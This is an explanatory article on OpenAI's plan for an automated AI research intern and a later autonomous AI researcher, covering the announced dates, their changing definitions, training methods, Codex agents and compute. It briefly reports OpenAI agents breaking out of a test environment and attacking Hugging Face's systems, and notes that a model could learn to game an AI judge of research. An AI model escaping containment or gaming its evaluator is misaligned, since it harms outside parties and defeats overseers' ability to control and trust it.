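# OpenAI's plan to build an AI research intern and then an autonomous AI researcher

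## The two targets and how OpenAI announced them

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, is trying to automate its own research and has set two targets with dates. The first was an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, meaning a system that can deliver larger research projects by itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, announced both targets on 28 October 2025. On 6 September 2026, the company said it had reached the first.

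Both systems are meant to do research on AI, which includes devising ways to make models more capable or better behaved, writing code to test those ideas, running the experiments and interpreting the results. An AI system that did this work well could help build a more capable successor, which could in turn help build another. The two dates have therefore drawn attention that a company's internal plans rarely get.

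### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write prose, answer questions and produce computer code. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in written steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) traces OpenAI's confidence in reasoning models to mid-2023, when an internal project called RLSlow produced its first results. He recalls that he and a colleague spent that night at the office, taking in the thought that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime.

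Reinforcement learning is central to training such models. The model tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Training uses computing power, and so does the finished model each time it works on a problem. The second use is called test-time compute (OpenAI also says "in-context compute"). With more of it, a model can reason for longer, try several approaches and check its work.

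An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a computing cluster. OpenAI's coding agent is called Codex. Both of the company's targets describe agents, since a research intern has to edit files, start experiments and read the results to be useful.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and hold to the values that people intend. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal someone gives it, from value alignment, whether it keeps to general principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. When he talks about the long-term importance of alignment research, he generally means value alignment.

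In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Writers differ on how large that share must be. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes RSI as models designing and building the next generation "with little human intervention". OpenAI treats RSI more as a matter of degree, writing of its "progress toward RSI" and of a "full RSI" that it does not yet know how to reach safely.

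### The livestream of October 2025

OpenAI announced the targets on the day it completed its corporate restructuring. It had begun as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the restructuring was complete after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission). The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time.

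Altman and Pachocki held a livestream the same day, joined for part of it by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder. According to the transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), Altman acknowledged that the new structure was the day's news but put it off until near the end. He wanted to begin with the company's research goals and promised an "unusual level of transparency" about them because, he said, the public had an interest in knowing.

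Pachocki then gave the dates. He had joined OpenAI in 2017 from theoretical computer science and competitive programming and had been chief scientist since 2024, according to AiNews.com's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist*, a summary of an interview in *Nature*. Before giving the two targets on the livestream, he said that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might be less than a decade from superintelligence, by which he meant systems smarter than any person on a large number of important measures. He said a good way to track progress towards it was to ask how long a person would need for the tasks that models could already do. He put the figure at about five hours for the models of the day, citing their results against the best contestants at events such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students.

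That measure is generous, because contest problems are short, self-contained and easy to mark, and research seldom is. Five hours at an olympiad need not translate into five hours of useful work in a laboratory. But Pachocki's argument depended less on the current figure than on how far it could grow. He saw room to increase test-time compute by "orders and orders of magnitude". He reasoned that it would be acceptable to use entire data centres on a problem as important as a scientific breakthrough, and that models were using far less than that.

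He then said that OpenAI was planning for AI research interns that could meaningfully speed up its researchers by September 2026, and for "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said the company planned and organised around these dates but "may be quite wrong about them".

When Altman took over again, he repeated both targets with blunter caveats. "We have set goals and missed them miserably before," he told viewers. He called the two dates "plausible" and described the effort behind them as the core of the research programme. He also posted the goals on X, where he added that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, and warned that OpenAI "may totally fail" at the goal. A single assistant working for one person would not need that many processors, so the plan presumably involved a great many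 agents at once, agents that reason for a very long time, or both.

In the question session, a viewer asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, and Altman's answer gave one reason for announcing goals that might fail. AGI is the usual name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and Altman thought the term had become "hugely overloaded". He argued that it was more useful to define an automated AI researcher and name a date for it than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. Outsiders can at least ask in March 2028 whether OpenAI has what it described. How well they can answer depends on how tightly OpenAI defines an automated AI researcher, and on the livestream neither man went much beyond the phrases above.

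The research goals also supported a financial case. Altman said OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of computing infrastructure, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years, and would need much more if the work Pachocki had described succeeded. An automated researcher would give OpenAI a reason to buy computers on that scale and would use them heavily. This financial case is part of the context for the dates, but it does not make them a sales pitch. Pachocki had presented them as working dates, and a company trying only to impress investors would hardly volunteer that it might fail.

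Press accounts differ on who announced the targets. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, published in September 2026, credits Altman. A writer for The Information who covered the livestream at the time singled out Pachocki's "very specific prediction", and the order of the transcript better supports crediting him. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* called the two dates OpenAI's first official timeline for AI research.

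### The "North Star" interview and the spring of 2026

Pachocki described the plan again in an interview with *MIT Technology Review* in March 2026, almost five months after the dates were announced. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), published on 20 March, reported that the project was now the company's "North Star" for the next few years and combined its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The interview added that the intern would take on tasks that would occupy a person for a few days, and that the system planned for 2028 would consist of many agents working together, which Pachocki pictured as "a whole research lab in a data center".

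"North Star" here has its ordinary figurative sense of a fixed point to steer by, and is not the name of a product or the codename of a secret project. OpenAI does use codenames for models. A news report that Parekh quotes in *AI*, a newsletter post from the same spring, gives "Spud" as the codename of the next major model. Pachocki's later usage confirms the figurative sense, because by September 2026 he was writing of "three north stars", without capitals, of which the automated researcher was the first.

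Altman does not appear to have made a separate statement in March about the two dates. He came closest on a podcast shortly after OpenAI decided on 24 March to close Sora, its tool for generating video from text, a decision that lost it a $1 billion deal with Disney. He explained that OpenAI needed to concentrate its computing power and product capacity on the "next generation of automated researchers and companies" (Business Today, 2026). He compared the moment to the early days of GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, when OpenAI had dropped robotics and other projects that were going well to put everything into one, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. He also described a near future in which automated researchers could fit a decade of scientific discovery into a single year, according to the podcast's page, Mostly Human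 with Laurie Segall's *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman*.

None of this changed either target, but it shows that OpenAI was willing to close a well-known product for them. That is stronger evidence of a priority than repeating the dates again would have been.

### The joint plan of June 2026

On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) published *Built for broad benefit*, an essay about OpenAI's direction. The first of its three main goals was to build an automated AI researcher. The other two were to accelerate the economy and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". Altman and Pachocki expected that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. They also gave alignment as a reason for pursuing it, because they thought human researchers would need AI systems working alongside them to make enough progress.

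Altman and Pachocki described the March 2028 target more mildly than before. Instead of describing a fully automated researcher, they wrote that OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems in tandem with its own staff. They also wrote that entirely automating everything was not the future they wanted and would be dangerous. OpenAI was filing to sell shares to the public at about this time, as ThePrint noted in *What are Sam Altman's current plans for 'phase 3' of OpenAI?* (2026). Companies in that position tend to choose their words carefully, but Altman and Pachocki did not give this as a reason, and the milder wording may simply reflect what they thought.

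OpenAI's researchers had begun to talk as if the first target was close. In July Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told The Information that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's latest announced model, over a human research intern. He was answering a reporter's question at a conference where OpenAI was recruiting, and his answer is one insider's preference rather than a measurement.

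### The claim of September 2026

On 6 September, the Sunday of the American Labor Day weekend, OpenAI published two posts together. In one of them, *Research acceleration* (2026), it formally claimed that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal it announced the previous autumn. The post used the definition of a research intern given at the start of this section, repeated March 2028 as the date for the automated researcher, and reported "strong progress" towards it. The company added that people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system. OpenAI had chosen the target, written the definition and taken the measurements itself, but it published a good deal of its data, on how heavily its researchers used agents and how often the agents succeeded. It also argued that the law should require it and other companies to track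 their progress towards RSI in public.

*An Alien Mind*, the other post, sets out the three north stars. Pachocki described the first as building an automated AI researcher, working with it on the alignment problem and finding ways for people to stay part of the process. He devoted the essay to that goal alone because he considered it by far the most urgent. He wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution" and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. A recent incident helps explain his caution. A group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused part of its training in response.

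Altman made the claim in person on 29 September at DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers. *'We now have an AI research intern'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he told an audience of 2,500 in San Francisco, "We now have an AI research intern." Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at the company, followed him on stage with figures on how often its models finish research tasks without help. By Constantin's account, Altman said OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would reach this goal within twelve months. His original statement, in October 2025, was more guarded. He called the goal plausible, after warning that "we may be totally wrong".

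## What separates an intern from an autonomous researcher

OpenAI named its two targets after human jobs, which gives only a rough idea of how they differ. Pachocki was more exact in March 2026, when the host of the podcast *Unsupervised Learning* asked how OpenAI would know that it had an intern. He said that an intern works without a person for a shorter time and needs a more specific task than an autonomous researcher, according to an edited transcript from The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*.

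### Time alone and specificity of the task

Pachocki's examples differed in how specific the task was. For 2026, he expected a system that could try out a researcher's particular idea for improving the models, or follow an instruction such as "Run this evaluation differently" (an evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves). He did not expect one that would succeed if told "Go improve model capability" or "Go solve alignment". A researcher who asks for a different evaluation has already decided what the work is and roughly what a finished job looks like, but a system told to solve alignment must first decide which part of the problem to attack and what would count as progress on it.

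He said that models were not far from working by themselves for a couple of days, but he didn't say how long the automated researcher would work.

Pachocki thinks that long tasks and vague tasks are hard for much the same reason. If a mathematical problem is precisely specified but would take a year to solve, everyone knows what success would look like, he said, yet "what you should do on the first day is a very open-ended problem". A system that cannot handle vagueness will therefore fail at long tasks, however exact its instructions. But a system could be good at short, vague tasks, such as spending ten minutes finding what looks odd in a graph, and still fail at one that takes a month.

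OpenAI has also measured time in two ways. In the podcast, Pachocki meant how long the system runs without a person. In September, when OpenAI announced that it had its intern, it meant how long the task would take a skilled researcher, which it put at "a few days". The two measures can differ widely. An agent may write in an hour what would take a person a day, and an agent that spends two days waiting for a training run to finish has worked alone for two days without doing much. The September definition also requires only that the agent work "under human direction", so a person can step in and correct it, and OpenAI's success figures include tasks on which someone did.

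Later in the podcast, Pachocki returned to the difference between an intern and a truly autonomous researcher. He said that anyone who wanted to build something larger still had to supervise the models and needed an "overarching vision" of which building blocks fit together. In practice, specificity largely means that a person holds the plan and gives the intern one piece of it at a time.

### One project at both levels

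An invented but realistic project illustrates the difference between an intern and an autonomous researcher. In some common forms of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times and training compares the scores. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison and the computing power is wasted. One possible remedy is to skip such problems and use the computing power on problems that the model solves about half the time.

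With an intern, a human researcher notices the waste and thinks of the remedy. The researcher tells the agent to change the training code so that it skips any problem on which all eight attempts score the same. The researcher also tells it to train two small models with equal computing power, one with the change and one without, and compare them on problems neither has seen. So the researcher has chosen the question and outlined the experiment. The agent writes the code and settles the details, such as how often to retry a skipped problem in case the model has since improved.

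The agent also watches the runs and repairs what breaks. Some developers were already delegating this work when OpenAI announced its targets. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) includes a post from that week in which the developer xjdr reported that Codex now ran most of their experiments. The post showed Codex managing 16 runs at once and tracing the cause of two crashes.

Suppose the agent reports after two days that the model trained with the change scored higher. Its report may include an explanation, but the human researcher has to decide whether to believe it. The change may have helped for the intended reason, or the test problems may have resembled the ones that training now favoured. Then someone must decide what to do next. Pachocki said that when OpenAI sets priorities among methods, it asks whether its researchers understand a method, whether it will scale, and whether they can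 build on it later or it is a one-off. An intern can gather evidence on each of these questions, but people answer them.

A larger test would also need processors that other projects want. In the interview *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that each part of the research organisation ties perhaps three to five bets to the main roadmap. Those bets get large blocks of computing power, and managers have a flexible pool for other ideas they believe in. The skipping rule would probably start with computing power from a manager's pool and would need good results there to get more.

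An autonomous researcher might start with a one-sentence instruction to get more improvement out of the computing power that OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning. Nobody tells it about wasted attempts, so it has to find them in the records of past training runs. It may also find in those records that a scoring program marks right answers wrong, and it has to choose which problem to pursue first. It designs the experiments, including one that checks whether the test problems make the new method look better than it is, and then writes the code and monitors the runs as an intern would.

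It also interprets the results and decides what to do next. If the gain shrinks as the models get larger, the system must judge whether a better skipping rule would preserve the gain or whether to drop the idea and turn to the scoring program. It might make dozens of such choices over several weeks before it gives anyone a tested method and the evidence for it. People would presumably still set the goal and the budget, since Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that "deciding what is worth doing" would be a key long-term role for people.

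The intern and the autonomous researcher do much the same coding and supervision of runs. They differ in who picks the question and who judges the answer, and mistakes in those steps do more damage when the system works alone for longer. A person who misreads the intern's first result has lost two days, while an autonomous researcher that makes the same mistake may build a month of experiments on it.

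Some systems would fall between an intern and an autonomous researcher. Chen expects models to do research from end to end eventually, and he thinks this will make researchers valuable mainly for their ideas. Such a system could turn a one-sentence description of the skipping rule into a finished method without help, but a person would still have to think of the rule. By Pachocki's measures, it would score high on time working alone but only moderately on specificity.

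Pachocki does not expect the systems of 2028 to match people in all ways, and does not think they have to. He has argued more than once, including in *An Alien Mind*, that AI becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses "enough" human capabilities. A system with poorer instincts than a good scientist might compensate by testing forty skipping rules where a person would have time for four. But the number of tests is limited because each one uses processors, and Chen said that what sets researchers apart is how often they are "pointed in the right direction".

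### How the wording changed

OpenAI's leaders have described the two systems in noticeably different words since they announced them.

| Statement | The intern | The researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki on the livestream, October 2025 | "quite capable" interns that can "meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a large amount of computing power | a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects"; "fully automated" |
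| Pachocki in interviews, March 2026 | takes on specific technical ideas, and tasks that would occupy a person for a few days | many agents working together on problems too large for people |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | no mention | "a significant fraction of our research" done by AI in tandem with staff |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment |

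OpenAI's definition of the intern became easier to meet in one respect. In October 2025, part of Pachocki's definition was that the intern had to speed up OpenAI's researchers. In September 2026, OpenAI defined it by the tasks it could carry out. An agent could complete a three-day task without saving anyone time if a person then had to spend three days checking the work. OpenAI wrote in the same post that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it presented this as an impression shared by many of its staff, not as part of the definition.

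The word "including" also makes the September definition easier to satisfy. Under a literal reading, an agent that mostly did one-hour jobs and occasionally managed a three-day one would qualify. But Pachocki had talked about tasks of a few days, and about specific instructions, six months before the company declared success, so OpenAI did not invent the standard after the fact.

The September definition also leaves out the number of GPUs that Altman gave in his post on X. This omission matters less than it may seem, because an intern that did the same work on fewer GPUs would be better.

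The changes in OpenAI's description of the researcher are harder to interpret. In October 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) took the target to mean an AI that could handle entire research projects autonomously, which was the natural reading of what Pachocki had said. Altman called it a "legitimate AI researcher" on the livestream and a "true" one in his post. The adjectives made the goal sound more demanding but didn't add a way to test whether OpenAI had met it. Pachocki's March 2026 description was actually more demanding, because a system that handles problems too large for people has to do more than replace one scientist.

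The June version is by far the easiest to meet. Suppose that by March 2028 agents write nearly all of OpenAI's research code and run nearly all of its experiments, while people still choose every question and judge every result. Altman and Pachocki could then fairly say that AI did a significant fraction of the research, even though OpenAI would have many AI interns but no automated researcher. They may not have meant to lower the target, though. They gave the fraction as an "internal belief" about March 2028, their stated goal was still to build an automated AI researcher, and in September OpenAI again gave that date for the automated researcher.

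Whether "under human supervision" is a retreat from "fully automated" depends on what the supervisor does. The head of a laboratory supervises experienced scientists who run whole projects by themselves, so a system can fit both descriptions in that sense. But in the March podcast, Pachocki had distinguished interns from truly autonomous researchers by their need for supervision. If the 2028 system needs a person to fit the pieces together, it falls short of his earlier standard. OpenAI's September phrase covers both a system that needs such help and one that merely accepts oversight.

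There is a good case for the milder reading. In *An Alien Mind*, published the same day, Pachocki treats the human role as something to preserve deliberately, and he considers keeping people involved harder than building the automated researcher. On that reading, "fully automated" describes what the system could do, and "under human supervision" describes how OpenAI intends to use it. The two are difficult for outsiders to separate. If people approve every step, nobody learns whether the system could have managed without them, unless OpenAI also runs trials in which they don't intervene.

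None of OpenAI's published descriptions of its 2028 target requires the system to choose its own research questions or build its own successor. *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, sets a stricter standard. It describes AI research and development with no human involved, by a system that could plausibly build its successor autonomously. OpenAI could meet its own target without meeting Clark's standard, so forecasts about the two are not interchangeable.

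OpenAI has also never said how often either system must succeed. At its developer conference in September, the company said its models finish more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help, Constantin reported. Without a threshold, there is no way to tell whether that rate is high enough for either system. A one-in-three success rate may be very useful if failures are obvious within minutes, but it may do more harm than good if they look like successes.

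OpenAI has not set a limit on cost either. An automated researcher that needed an entire data centre to finish one project would fit the October 2025 wording as well as one that was cheap to run, though it would speed up research far less.

The descriptions also do not specify who judges the work. This is manageable for the intern, because the person who set a well-defined task can usually tell whether the agent did it. An open-ended project has no known answer to check the result against. Pachocki said on the podcast that his own test is whether a model produces an insight that would intrigue him if it came from someone on his team. Scientists often judge colleagues this way, but outsiders cannot apply the test. Altman spoke in *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* of defining the automated researcher. Eleven months later, the company defined the intern in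 the post that announced its arrival but gave no comparable definition of the researcher.

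## How the models are trained and run for long tasks

OpenAI has said more about how it hopes to build an automated researcher than about what would count as one. On the *Unsupervised Learning* podcast in March 2026, Pachocki said he expected Codex to evolve steadily towards more autonomy and longer running times. He thought OpenAI already had the pieces of the intern and mostly had to put them together, according to The Transcript Desk. Those pieces are a few training methods, which OpenAI applies with increasing computing power, and the software that lets a trained model work on real files and computers.

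### From text prediction to open-ended work

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. By OpenAI's account, larger pretrained models stay coherent for longer, even if nobody trains them specifically for long tasks. A model bases each new piece of text on what it has already written, so an early error can cause later ones. A model that predicts better makes fewer errors and can stay coherent for longer. Pachocki said on the podcast that models would manage longer and longer tasks even if OpenAI were not meaningfully expanding reinforcement learning. He reasoned that as pretraining makes models more consistent, they also get better at recognizing good half-finished work.

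OpenAI next trains the models with reinforcement learning on hard problems in mathematics and programming. A program scores each attempt by checking the answer or running the code, so nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. A model can often solve an easy problem with its first idea, but on a hard one it does better if it notices dead ends and goes back. OpenAI says its models have learned from such problems to backtrack, keep track of very long texts and split work into subtasks. Finding out why a training run crashed takes the same skills, because the first explanation is often wrong and the evidence may be scattered across thousands of lines of logs.

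Pachocki recalled that OpenAI planned to use reinforcement learning to teach the model first to reason in text, then to use tools and act in an environment, then to see, and eventually to control a physical body. In March he said the company was well into the stage of acting and seeing. Training attempts are longer and messier with tools, because the model issues a series of commands, reads the results and adjusts, instead of producing one answer. Its score may depend on whether the software works at the end.

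OpenAI is now extending this training to tasks with no simple check, such as judging whether an experiment was worth running. On the podcast, Pachocki reported "very encouraging signs" but did not describe the method. OpenAI already does something similar when it trains its models to behave well. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki explains that another AI usually evaluates the model's actions against written principles, and training rewards the model accordingly. He considers this very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. An AI judge of research would probably have a similar weakness, and a model trained against it for long enough could learn to produce poor research that the judge scores highly.

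Pachocki also concedes in the essay that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. This matters for the 2028 target because an autonomous researcher also has to choose questions and interpret results, which are much harder to score than running code and fixing crashes, the tasks that take up much of an intern's time.

### Judging partial progress

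Pachocki thinks long tasks and vague tasks are hard for much the same reason, which is easiest to understand by looking at training. A model can attempt a one-hour programming problem thousands of times in parallel, and OpenAI has all the scores within about an hour. If the problem takes a year, OpenAI waits a year for the first score, and that one score has to cover thousands of decisions. A failed project may have contained fifty good weeks and one bad one, but OpenAI can't tell which was which from the final score.

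In Pachocki's example of a mathematical problem that takes a year, the model may have proved a special case by the end of the first day. Nobody can mark that proof's contribution to the full solution right or wrong, because it is valuable if the method extends to the general case and nearly worthless if it relies on a trick that works only once. The first day's work is therefore as hard to grade as an essay or a business plan, even though the complete solution is easier to grade.

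The model therefore has to estimate whether it is getting closer to its goal. If its estimates are good, it can abandon a dead end after days instead of months. Good estimates could also help in training, since OpenAI could reward a promising week of work without waiting for a year-long task to finish. Pachocki said that the central challenge was to make models work over a very long duration and to "teach them to evaluate partial progress". Asked later why many users still couldn't get hundred-step tasks to work, he again said that much depended on models becoming intelligent enough to recognise whether they were making progress.

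Length and vagueness pose slightly different difficulties, though. A long mathematical problem has a reliable check at the end, so a model that misjudges its progress will eventually fail visibly. Developers can also train the model on shorter problems of the same kind, where the check comes sooner, and hope that its judgement carries over. A vague task may never have such a check. If a model misjudges which line of alignment research is promising, its final report may look just as good as a correct one. Progress on long, well-specified tasks is therefore encouraging evidence about vague ones, but it doesn't cover tasks where nobody ever learns the right answer.

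### Why mathematics was the yardstick

Mathematics suited OpenAI because its problems can be as hard as anyone likes and still have a definite answer. On the podcast, Pachocki said it is harder to judge whether a model has written good software, because a program can pass its tests and still be badly organised or mishandle unusual cases. In mathematics, OpenAI could see its models fail simple problems, then solve those but fail problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and each failure gave researchers something obvious to work on.

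He also believes that mathematical reasoning transfers to AI research, and noted that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians or in other theoretical fields. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because people who are good at mathematics may be good at research for reasons that don't apply to a model trained on mathematics.

By March 2026, OpenAI's models had solved the sixth olympiad problem, traditionally among the hardest in the contest, and were moving into research mathematics. Pachocki was especially impressed by their results on First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists released unpublished problems from their own work. OpenAI had a model in training at the time, and a researcher began prompting it by hand. One problem came from the field of Pachocki's doctorate, and he said the model produced ideas in about an hour that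 he would have been proud to reach in a week or two.

The same challenge showed why mathematics was becoming a less convenient yardstick. OpenAI had to find specialists to check the proofs, which takes far longer than comparing an answer with a key. It was also running out of sufficiently difficult tests with answer keys. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The model had also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. It scored 41% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks, which are closer to a research assistant's daily work. The two scores are not on a common scale, but the data science tasks can guide further improvement more than a test the model has nearly completed.

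Pachocki has given two reasons for moving the focus elsewhere. In March he said that models had become capable enough to materially change the economy and research, so OpenAI wanted its next ones to be useful in the real world. In September he wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with additional focus, but that it did not prioritize this because it felt urgency about recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research.

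*An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the essay, does not welcome that choice. It favors AI that is better at mathematical or, better still, medical research and worse at improving itself, and it blames competition for pushing development the other way. The choice is consistent with OpenAI's plan, though. If mathematics was valuable mainly as a measure of reasoning, it makes sense to measure AI research directly once the models can do some of it.

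### Learning while working

Human researchers learn things during a long project, such as which data files are unreliable and which colleague to ask about them. A language model normally stops changing once its training ends, so during a project it can learn only from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. A model given a few examples of an unfamiliar task in that window can often do the next one. This is called in-context learning, and it takes far fewer examples than retraining. Pachocki said that reinforcement learning could be a very data-efficient way to improve a model at a specific task, but that in-context learning was even more efficient.

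Some researchers think this falls short of continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skill from experience as people do. The podcast's host said that new companies were forming to work on the problem and that some people had left OpenAI to pursue it. He said they argued partly that reinforcement learning alone would not achieve it or would be very inefficient.

Pachocki replied that he was "a little confused" by this movement. He agreed that continual learning was the goal, but thought OpenAI had been working on it all along. He thought GPT-3 was exciting in 2020 because it could learn from examples in its context, and that this had driven the effort to build larger models. Reinforcement learning then helps the models learn in context more efficiently. He accepted that there were "more ideas and steps to take", but said scaling pretraining and reinforcement learning had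 produced the most progress so far.

His reply is persuasive for a task that fits in the context window, but longer projects overflow it. Until recently, the usual remedy was compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Each summary can lose details, such as why an earlier repair failed, and the agent may try that repair again. OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative in Codex with GPT-6 Astra. The agent keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search the earlier windows for a test result or requirement missing from its notes.

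The model also uses a long context more reliably than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 96% on a test of retrieving particular passages from texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74%.

Notes preserve facts better than skill. An agent can record that a dataset contains duplicates, but a scientist's sense of what will work, developed over years in a field, is harder to write down. If that kind of learning requires changes to the model itself, the critics have a valid objection that longer memory would not resolve. But good notes may be enough for the intern, whose tasks take a person a few days.

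### Codex as the working system

A language model alone only produces text. Codex combines a model with a harness, the software that connects the model to tools. The model reads the task and writes a command, such as one to open a file or start a program. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's context. The model then uses the output to choose its next step. The cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete or a person stops it.

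Much of what an agent can accomplish depends on what its harness can access. Pachocki said part of the work on long tasks was "very pragmatic" and involved giving models access to the right context, files and infrastructure. For AI research, that includes OpenAI's code, records of earlier experiments and the computing clusters that run new ones. He also wanted AI systems on Slack, the workplace messaging service, where they could learn from the discussions there. He did not expect harness design to limit the models for long, and said Codex already worked quite well outside programming.

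Codex quickly became the main system for OpenAI's own work. Until August 2025, it produced less than a tenth of the text that the average employee generated with OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). By March, Pachocki said, the company did most of its coding with Codex. In the research department, median output from Codex and ChatGPT combined was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

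Part of this growth comes from running agents side by side. A researcher can start several agents on different jobs, and an agent can start subagents, for example to search the code for a fault while it prepares an experiment. In its September post, OpenAI reported that a growing number of researchers had at least four agents and subagents running at once at some point in the day. By June, the heaviest one per cent of daily users across the company were generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to at least seven agents working throughout an eight-hour day.

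Parallel agents speed up only divisible work. Eight agents can test eight learning rates at once, but they need someone to coordinate them and cannot interpret the results until the runs finish. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can now ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but it waits for a reply when the decision is important. OpenAI says earlier models sometimes treated a user's correction as a new goal and lost track of the original request, which is a serious fault in a system that people steer while it works.

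All this uses a lot of test-time compute. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. At GPT-6 Astra's launch price, $600 would buy 12 million output tokens. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, but the processors can't be used for training or experiments while they run the agents.

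### The computing power behind the plan

By October 2025, OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of infrastructure, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. The Decoder reported at the time that the partners included Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and SoftBank. Separately from these commitments, Altman hoped to build what amounted to a factory for infrastructure, able to add a gigawatt of computing capacity every week at about $20 billion per gigawatt over five years.

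Altman expected the intern to use hundreds of thousands of GPUs. A modern AI processor, with its share of cooling and networking, draws very roughly one to two kilowatts, so 300,000 of them would need 0.3 to 0.6 gigawatts. That would be enormous by the standards of 2025, but at most 2% of the 30 gigawatts OpenAI planned to build. The remaining capacity would have to serve customers, train new models and run experiments, including those the agents proposed.

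Pachocki said on the podcast that OpenAI explicitly reserves a large share of its computing power for the most scalable methods, which it believes do most to raise general intelligence. He admitted that this was not always the most efficient use, because there is always a smaller project that would go slightly faster with the same processors. But if the company gave processors to every such project, it would spread itself across too many projects and fail at the most important ones.

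OpenAI has followed this policy since about 2017. According to *An Alien Mind*, consistent gains from larger training runs convinced the company to seek far more computing power and concentrate on a few scalable directions. Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way, and he calls automated AI research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". The attraction is that a laboratory can buy processors much faster than it can hire and train scientists. Whether more processors produce proportionally more research depends partly on how reliably the agents can complete a long project.

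### Whether errors compound

Doug Downey, a researcher at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has raised an objection to long autonomous projects. The more tasks an agent has to chain together, the less likely it is to get all of them right. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would complete a 20-step project only 36% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99% would complete it 82% of the time.

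By the same formula, a small gain in reliability lets an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 13 steps, which rises to about 69 steps at 99%. Cutting the error rate to a fifth therefore makes the feasible project about five times as long. This is one reason time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, can grow quickly.

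Downey's objection probably draws on AstaBench, a collection of more than 2,400 research problems that he helped to create. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 57 agents, and GPT-5 in a basic harness scored 44% overall. In the hardest part, an agent received a research idea and a description of the steps, and had to deliver working code and a written report. One task was to test whether prompts that work well for large models also help small ones. The best agents completed up to about 70% of the individual steps, but completed every step in at most 5% of the projects. If a project had ten independent steps and an agent had a 70% chance of completing each, it would complete all ten about 3% of the time.

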